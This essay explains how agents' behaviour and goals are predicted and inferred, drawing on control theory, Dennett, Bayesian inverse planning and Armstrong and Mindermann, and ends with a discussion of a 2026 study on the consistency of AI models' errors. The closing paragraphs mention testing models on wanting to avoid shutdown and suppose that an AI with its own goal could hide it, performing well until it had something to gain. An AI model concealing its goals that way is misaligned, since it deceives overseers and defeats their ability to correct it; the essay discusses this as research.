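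The same limit applies to a heater that can keep a room at most 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. When the temperature outside falls to −10°C, the room can be no warmer than 15°C, whatever the thermostat is set to. An observer again needs a weather forecast to predict the room's temperature on such a night.

A controller can also have enough responses but too little information. Touchette and Lloyd prove that

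entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without looking + information gathered

If the helmsman has twelve settings but thick fog hides the current, any setting he picks shifts all twelve possible landing places by the same distance, so he removes no uncertainty about where he will land. If he can tell only whether the current is weak (0 to 3 berths), medium (4 to 7) or strong (8 to 11), he has 1.6 bits of information. The landing place started with log₂12, or 3.6 bits, of entropy, so at least 2 bits remain, which is the uncertainty of four equally likely berths.

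A controller can sometimes remove uncertainty without observing anything. If the river narrowed into a channel that led every boat to the same berth, the helmsman could land there in fog. Touchette and Lloyd allow for this in the first term on the right. A controller needs information when its actions only rearrange the possible states, but it may need none when an action takes many states to one. The sloping table of a pinball machine leads balls on many different paths to the same hole, while the driver's route to the airport depends on information he picks up along the way. Both destinations are predictable, but the first term accounts for this in the ball's case and the second mostly accounts for it in the driver's.

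### What physics could leave out

Dennett distinguishes three methods of prediction, which he calls stances. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses an object's state and the laws of nature, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that an object will work as its makers intended, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, the observer uses an agent's goals and beliefs, as the passenger does with his friend.

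The simpler methods fail in unusual conditions. To predict what an alarm clock will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium, an observer must use physics. In the earlier paper *Intentional Systems*, Dennett holds that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, unless the designers built it in. A careful passenger in a friend's car uses all three stances. He predicts the destination from his friend's goal, the result of turning the key from the car's design, and the chance of a puncture from the condition of the tires.

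The intentional stance can predict long chains of events. Dennett imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has ever happened, yet people can easily predict many of the consequences. The president would consult the Cabinet and relieve the secretary of his duties while officials investigated. Journalists would report this, editorials would comment on the reports, and readers would write letters about the editorials. No practical extension of physics could predict these events.

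Dennett's example of Martians observing a Wall Street broker comes from a serious objection by Robert Nozick. The Martians can calculate the broker's every movement, so they don't need the intentional stance to predict him, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. Dennett had denied that a lectern has desires because crediting it with them improves nobody's predictions, and by that test the Martians could deny that we have desires. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* describes this as the objection that the stance is relative to the observer, which would mean that whether someone has goals depends on who is watching.

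Dennett replies that although observers can choose whether to use the intentional stance, its success is an objective fact, and Martians who ignored it would miss a real pattern in human behaviour. He adds that the Martians couldn't avoid the stance entirely, because a Martian who bets against an Earthling about when a car will arrive already treats the Earthling as someone who has beliefs and wants to win.

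In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. His examples are pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which produces five black bars, but he randomly changes some of the dots. Sending a picture one dot at a time takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions often takes fewer.

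How much a sender can save depends on the noise. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes at least 730 bits on average, so the sender can still save some bits after describing the bars. If half are wrong, there is no pattern left and no saving. A sender who only needs to convey the general appearance can send "bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong" in very few bits. The passenger's forecast resembles this short message because it gives the destination and leaves out the turns.

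The appeal to shorter descriptions seems a good answer to the claim that goals exist only in the observer's mind, because whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on who is looking. But it doesn't distinguish agents from other things, since a ball rolling into a valley also has a short description. Knowing people's goals also wouldn't improve the Martians' predictions, just as knowing Alice's goal didn't help Bob once he could predict her every step.

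### How plans and physics depend on each other

The driver can carry out his plan only if he can predict some physics. He has to know that the brakes will slow the car and that turning the wheel left will turn the car left. Because feedback lets him correct errors later, he only needs to know roughly how the car will respond over the next few seconds. Similarly, the rower needed to know which way to steer, but her corrections could be much too large or too small.

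Plans fail where even this much prediction is impossible. Someone who throws a fair die properly has a one in six chance of getting a six, however badly they want it. The result depends on tiny differences in the throw, and they can't correct it once the die has left their hand. If the rules let them turn the die after it lands, they can get a six every time, like the planner who turned over a coin that had landed tails.

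Agents also make physical results predictable. A satellite knocked into a new orbit would stay there on its own, but engineers who control its thrusters can return it to the old one. An observer may therefore need to know the engineers' goals as well as the laws of gravity to predict its position next year. Flint imagines builders sealed in a large chamber with food, materials and a plan for a house. If someone removed a few walls during the night, the builders would put them back. An observer who tracked only the bricks would have no reason to expect a house.

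People can also make physical results less predictable, sometimes on purpose. A card player shuffles the pack so that nobody can tell which card comes next. Forecasting the level of a river below a dam may require knowing how much rain has fallen upstream, how much water the reservoir can hold, and whether the operators care more about preventing a flood or saving water for the summer.

### When the agent hears the forecast

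People can learn what others expect them to do and act differently, whereas an eclipse happens at the same time whether or not anyone has predicted it. Dennett's *True Believers* opens with Somerset Maugham's version of an old story in which a merchant's servant brings about his fate by trying to escape it. The servant meets Death in the market in Baghdad, thinks she has threatened him, and flees to Samarra. Death explains to the merchant that she was only surprised to see the servant in Baghdad, because she had an appointment with him that night in Samarra.

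A warning more often has the opposite effect. Suppose the friend has a 30% chance of arriving late if nobody warns him, and that the higher the risk he hears, the earlier he leaves. If the passenger announces a risk of q, the real risk becomes

30% − q/2

If the passenger announced a 30% risk, the risk would fall to 15%, making the forecast wrong. But an announcement of 20% would be correct, because the risk would then be 20%. Whenever the agent's response changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast remains correct after the agent hears it.

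If the listener's response changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once announced. Suppose the friend ignores any warning of 20% or less, and for anything higher leaves an hour early, which cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. The real risk is then 30% if the passenger announces 20% or less and 5% if he announces more, so he can't tell his friend an accurate forecast. He could still write one down and keep it to himself.

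How an agent reacts to a forecast also depends on what it predicts. If the passenger says, "You'll take the ring road", his friend could easily take the tunnel to prove him wrong, since he wants to reach the airport and hardly minds which way he goes. The forecast that they will reach the airport gives the friend no such reason to change, because he is already trying to get there. A prediction that he will fail gives him a reason to try harder, if he believes he can still do something about it.

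### Five forecasts

The table compares five results that someone might want to predict. For the die, the result is the number on a single throw, and for the business it is whether the owner makes a living from it.

| Case | Can an observer predict the steps? | Can an observer predict the result? | Can anything correct an error on the way? | Can hearing the forecast change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
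| Eclipse | Yes | Yes, decades ahead | No, but errors stay small | No |
| Die | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Only roughly | Yes, while the heating is strong enough | Yes, within minutes | No |
| Drive | Only partly | Usually | Yes, at every junction | Yes |
| New business | Only partly | Often not | Yes, but sometimes too late | Yes |

We can reliably predict an eclipse because very little disturbs the Moon. We can also reliably predict the temperature of a heated room, even though many things disturb it, because the heating compensates for them.

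The die is hard to predict on a single throw but not over many throws. In 6,000 throws, a fair die should show a six about 1,000 times, and the count will seldom be off by more than 60. Nothing corrects the deviations, but they mostly cancel out, so a casino that takes bets on thousands of throws can predict its income quite well.

The business is more like the drive, but almost everything that makes the drive predictable is weaker. The driver notices a missed turning within seconds, while a restaurant owner may need months to find out that she has chosen the wrong street, and by then she may have spent her savings. She may also overreact to outdated information, like the rower who steers by where she was one stroke earlier. For example, she may hire more staff just as the customers stop coming.

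Other people can work against a restaurant owner or respond to forecasts about her business. A rival may open across the road. A bank that reads a gloomy forecast may refuse her a loan, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. A forecast of large profits may prove wrong because it attracts more rivals. Someone who knows her goal can still predict that she will advertise and will probably change the menu if nobody orders the fish, but has much less reason to be sure that she will still be open in five years.

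## Telling a failed plan from a different goal

When a restaurant closes after a year, its owner may have planned to run it for a year and then sell the lease, though most people assume that she failed. Someone who knows only that it closed has to work out her goal from the result, which is the reverse of the forecaster's problem.

### From the result back to the goal

Suppose the friend sets off with his passenger and stops at the station. Bayes' rule turns the forecast round:

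P(g | O) = P(g) × P(O | g) / P(O)

Here P(O) is the probability the passenger would have given the outcome before the drive, summed over all the possible goals. A goal becomes more probable if the outcome was more likely under that goal than overall.

Before they left, the passenger thought the airport four times as likely a goal as the station, which makes the probabilities 80% and 20%. The driver reaches his goal 90% of the time, and his failures split evenly between the other two outcomes (the other destination and "elsewhere"). A driver heading for the airport therefore ends up at the station 5% of the time, and the probability that this one wanted the station is

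(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 = 0.82

If the driver succeeds only half the time, a drive meant for the airport ends at the station 25% of the time, and the probability that the station was the goal falls to 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. Even though they ended up at the station, the passenger should still think that his friend was probably trying to reach the airport.

| Where the drive ends | Station was the goal, at 90% success | Station was the goal, at 50% success |
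|---|---|---|
| Station | 82% | 33% |
| Elsewhere | 20% | 20% |
| Airport | 1% | 11% |

The less reliably an agent carries out its plans, the weaker the evidence its results give about its goals. An able driver is 18 times as likely to stop at the station when the station is the goal as when the airport is, but a weak driver is only twice as likely. With these starting probabilities, the driver has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time before a stop at the station makes the station the more likely goal. A stop anywhere else is no evidence either way, because drivers with either goal end up there equally often.

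The passenger may also be unsure how able his friend is. If he thinks his friend is equally likely to be the 90% driver or the 50% driver, then after they stop at the station he should assign a 54% probability to the station having been the goal and 58% to his friend being the weak driver. If the friend then says he wanted the airport, and the passenger believes him, the probability that he is the weak driver rises to 83%.

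### Reading the route

The passenger saw every turn as well as the place where the car stopped. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe how an observer could use all of them. He works out what a roughly rational agent would do under each goal, compares this with what the agent did, and applies Bayes' rule. In their model, an agent is likelier to take an action the better it serves the goal:

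P(action) ∝ exp(−β × expected cost of reaching the goal that way)

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses among its actions at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best one.

Suppose a driver reaches a fork where the left road is quicker to the station and the right road is quicker to the airport. For either destination, the slower road takes one unit of time longer. With β = 2, the driver takes the quicker road for his goal 88% of the time, and turning left raises the probability that he wants the station from 20% to 65%. With β = 0.5, he takes the quicker road only 62% of the time, and turning left raises that probability from 20% to 29%.

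Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal.

In some of the mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to place B. When the alien walked around the wall instead, participants thought B was less likely to be its goal than when it took the same path around a solid wall. An alien that wanted B would have used the gap. A rule based only on the alien's last movement would give the same answer in both cases.

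The model that best matched the ratings in this experiment gave the alien a 25% chance of changing its goal after each step. Participants thus seem to have given recent steps much more weight than early ones. That makes sense if agents often change goals, but it can also lead an observer to mistake one clumsy step for a new goal.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Baker and colleagues' formula treats mistakes as noise. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a system that infers goals from descriptions in ordinary language. It uses the same kind of formula and notes that the formula can account for deviations that are not systematic. A driver who misreads the same sign every day deviates systematically, so an observer would have to infer how he plans as well as what he wants.

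*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't determine both what a person wants and how they choose actions to get it. The paper describes a person by a *reward function*, which rates how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skill and biases. The result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

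For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function, even if it is just a planner that behaves the same way whatever the reward. Four explanations of why a driver always goes to the station show how different the possible goals can be.

| What the driver wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the station | Well |
| The exact opposite | He always picks the worst action for his goal |
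| Nothing | He makes these turns whatever he wants |
| At each junction, to make the turn he makes | He does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the right row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. The last two rows add only a line or two to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The second row is about as simple as the first, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other.

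A realistic account of a person's goals and biases is probably longer. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer but don't prove it. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic account is a single symbol.

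In one example, two opposite goals could lead a poker player to the same action. Alice has a full house, and only one pair of hidden cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win his money and expect to succeed because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards to beat her.

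Most people would say they could find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows what Bob holds. If she calls with the better hand, they would conclude that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but point out that it assumes Alice uses what she knows to get what she wants. They call beliefs like this, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, *normative assumptions*. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

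The result is a bigger problem for someone who wants to help the driver than for someone who wants to predict him. All four explanations in the table predict the same turns, but a helper who accepted the second would try to keep him away from the station. Forecasters have seen only a few drives, so they still have to assume something about how he plans to predict what he will do when the ring road is shut.

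### Models of mistaken planners

Small children seem to make such assumptions. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes experiments in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something. The infants then did what the adult had meant to do instead of copying the failed movements.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a model that can make similar inferences. It assumes that an agent plans only a limited way ahead, favouring positions that seem close to the goal. The agent carries out this partial plan and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. Such an agent can fail badly without making any random moves, because a position that looks close to the goal may be a dead end.

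Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested a fuller version on people. In one task, participants watched an agent in a maze try to reach one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opened only one door. In one animation, the agent used its key on the first door in front of the red gem without collecting the other two keys within reach, and got stuck at the second door.

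Participants recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they knew it would never reach the gem. The older model, with noisy actions, gave the red gem a lower probability at that moment. It assumes that the agent has worked out the whole route, so opening a door that led nowhere counted as evidence that the agent wanted something else. The model with short-sighted planning matched the participants' judgments.

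The fuller version also allows an agent to make a mistake carrying out its plan or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. In a second task, an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" built "paer" by mistake. People still thought it wanted "pear", while the older model rated "reap" more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across all the animations, the fuller model's probabilities correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people in the maze task and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the block task. In an earlier pilot study with eight people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 for their model and 0.51 for one with noisy actions. These groups are small, and Alanqary and colleagues chose their model's settings to maximise the match with people's judgements. When the agent in the maze took just a few false steps, models with only noisy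 actions did slightly better than the fuller model.

People could often tell what an agent wanted without knowing what had gone wrong. In the block task, 70% of participants noticed when there had been a mistake, but they correctly identified slips in execution only 20% of the time.

People can misjudge an agent's goal, so a model that closely matches their judgements may still be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared their model's answers with agents' known goals. In one test, five people moved through the tasks themselves. After seeing three-quarters of their moves, the model ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in the block task, which had five.

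The model stayed useful even when its assumptions about how an agent planned were wrong. In the maze, its accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the agents used a better estimate of distance than the model's. In the block task, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the agents used a cruder estimate than the model's. As with the driver, a more able agent's behaviour is better evidence of its goal.

These models avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming much of what it implies observers can't learn from behaviour. They take the possible goals from a short list, give each a starting probability, and assume a particular method of planning that aims at the goal, however imperfectly. This excludes a planner that always picks the worst action. Alanqary and colleagues also assume that the agent and the observer have the same picture of the world, so their model doesn't cover a driver who mistakes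 the station for the airport.

Researchers can relax some of these assumptions. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) drops the fixed list of goals and instead uses the agent's actions so far to suggest possible ones. For example, an observer who sees the letter i on top of n thinks of the word "pink". But the observer must still assume that the agent's actions tend to serve its goal, since otherwise the actions would not suggest any goals.

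### When the same failure repeats

If a driver stops at the station three days running, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, but he still may not want to be there. For the driver who succeeds 90% of the time, the probability of three accidental arrivals at the station is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000.

Observing repeated trips can't rule out a mistake that he makes every time. Suppose that, if he wants the airport, there is a 5% chance that his satnav has swapped the airport and the station. If it has, he would arrive at the station 90% of the time while trying to reach the airport.

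| Explanation | Before any drive | After one stop at the station | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants the station | 20% | 71% | 83% |
| He wants the airport and took a wrong turning each time | 76% | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| He wants the airport and his satnav is wrong | 4% | 14% | 17% |

After ten such drives the first and last figures would still be 83% and 17%, and a hundred more drives would not change them, because both explanations predict the same thing each day.

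But the passenger could distinguish the two cases by telling the driver where they are. A driver who wanted the airport would turn the car round, as Anscombe's shopper swaps the coffee for tea, while one who wanted the station would get out. An observer can test a suspected cause of failure by supplying a fact, a better tool or more time and seeing whether the result changes. If it doesn't, another goal becomes more likely, although the agent may instead have a weakness that the observer hasn't thought of.

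### Consistent and inconsistent errors in AI systems

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated attempts to study how AI systems fail. They asked whether a system's errors look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a muddle that serves no goal. To measure this, they split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely individual results scatter around their average. If a rower aiming for a jetty lands 3 metres downstream one day and 5 metres the next, her average squared error is (9 + 25)/2 = 17, of which 16 is squared bias and 1 is variance. Another rower, who lands 4 metres upstream and then 4 metres downstream, has an average squared error of 16, all of it variance.

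The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 6% for the first rower and 100% for the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing code, and answering questions about safety, such as whether the model would want to avoid being shut down. They usually asked each model each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.

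In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning a model did or the number of actions it took. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the rise. But among attempts at the same question, the longer half were still much less consistent than the shorter half, and about equally accurate. Even this doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, because a long argument may be able to make more answers to a question plausible than a short one can.

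Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, because averaging ten answers divides the variance by about ten and leaves the bias unchanged. But an agent can't average over irreversible actions, such as deleting a file.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

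### What a consistent error means

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay responding to the paper's original version, objects that a consistent error may come from inability. The smallest models in the imitation experiment missed the target because they couldn't follow the program's path, not because they had a different goal.

This objection is easy to check for a task that an agent either passes or fails. If it passes with probability s, its average error is 1 − s, its squared bias is (1 − s)², and its variance is s × (1 − s). Dividing the variance by the error gives

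error-incoherence = s

A driver who tries to reach the airport but gets there one time in ten has an error-incoherence of 10%, close to the 0% of a driver who never meant to go there. If the first driver is bad enough, we can't use this measure to tell the two apart. Similarly, agents in METR's repeated runs usually either passed a task every time or failed it every time, and the consistent failures probably came mostly from tasks that were too hard for them.

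The essay also objects that the measure ignores how rare errors are. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever be wrong. The formula above gives an incoherence of 99.9% for an agent that fails once in a thousand attempts. A rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as perfectly coherent.

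Inconsistent failures do provide some evidence about goals. Hägele and colleagues scored the coding tasks by which tests the repaired code passed, so high error-incoherence there means that a model often passed a test on one attempt and failed it on another. The model was evidently able to pass, and a steady wish to fail that test would explain the results poorly. But this conclusion depends on how outcomes are classified. A driver who wants his passenger to miss the flight could go to a different village each time. His failures would look inconsistent if they were classified by destination, even though he failed to reach the airport every time.

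The essay argues that the original paper emphasised the exceptions on model size, because in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. One of the paper's authors replied that the team agreed with some of the criticisms. The author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, since it can also mean making few errors or making related errors within a single attempt, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for AI safety.

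The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues explain that the term describes what errors look like, not how often they occur. They now call the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence inconsistent, and say their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises as models reason and act for longer. They also warn that consistent errors could come to dominate if developers train a system for the wrong objective.

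The revised paper still predicts that advanced AI systems will be more likely to cause accidents through erratic behaviour than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Its experiments give this only limited support, because a system with its own goal would usually have little reason to get a science question wrong. It could answer as well as it could and reveal its goal only when it had something to gain.
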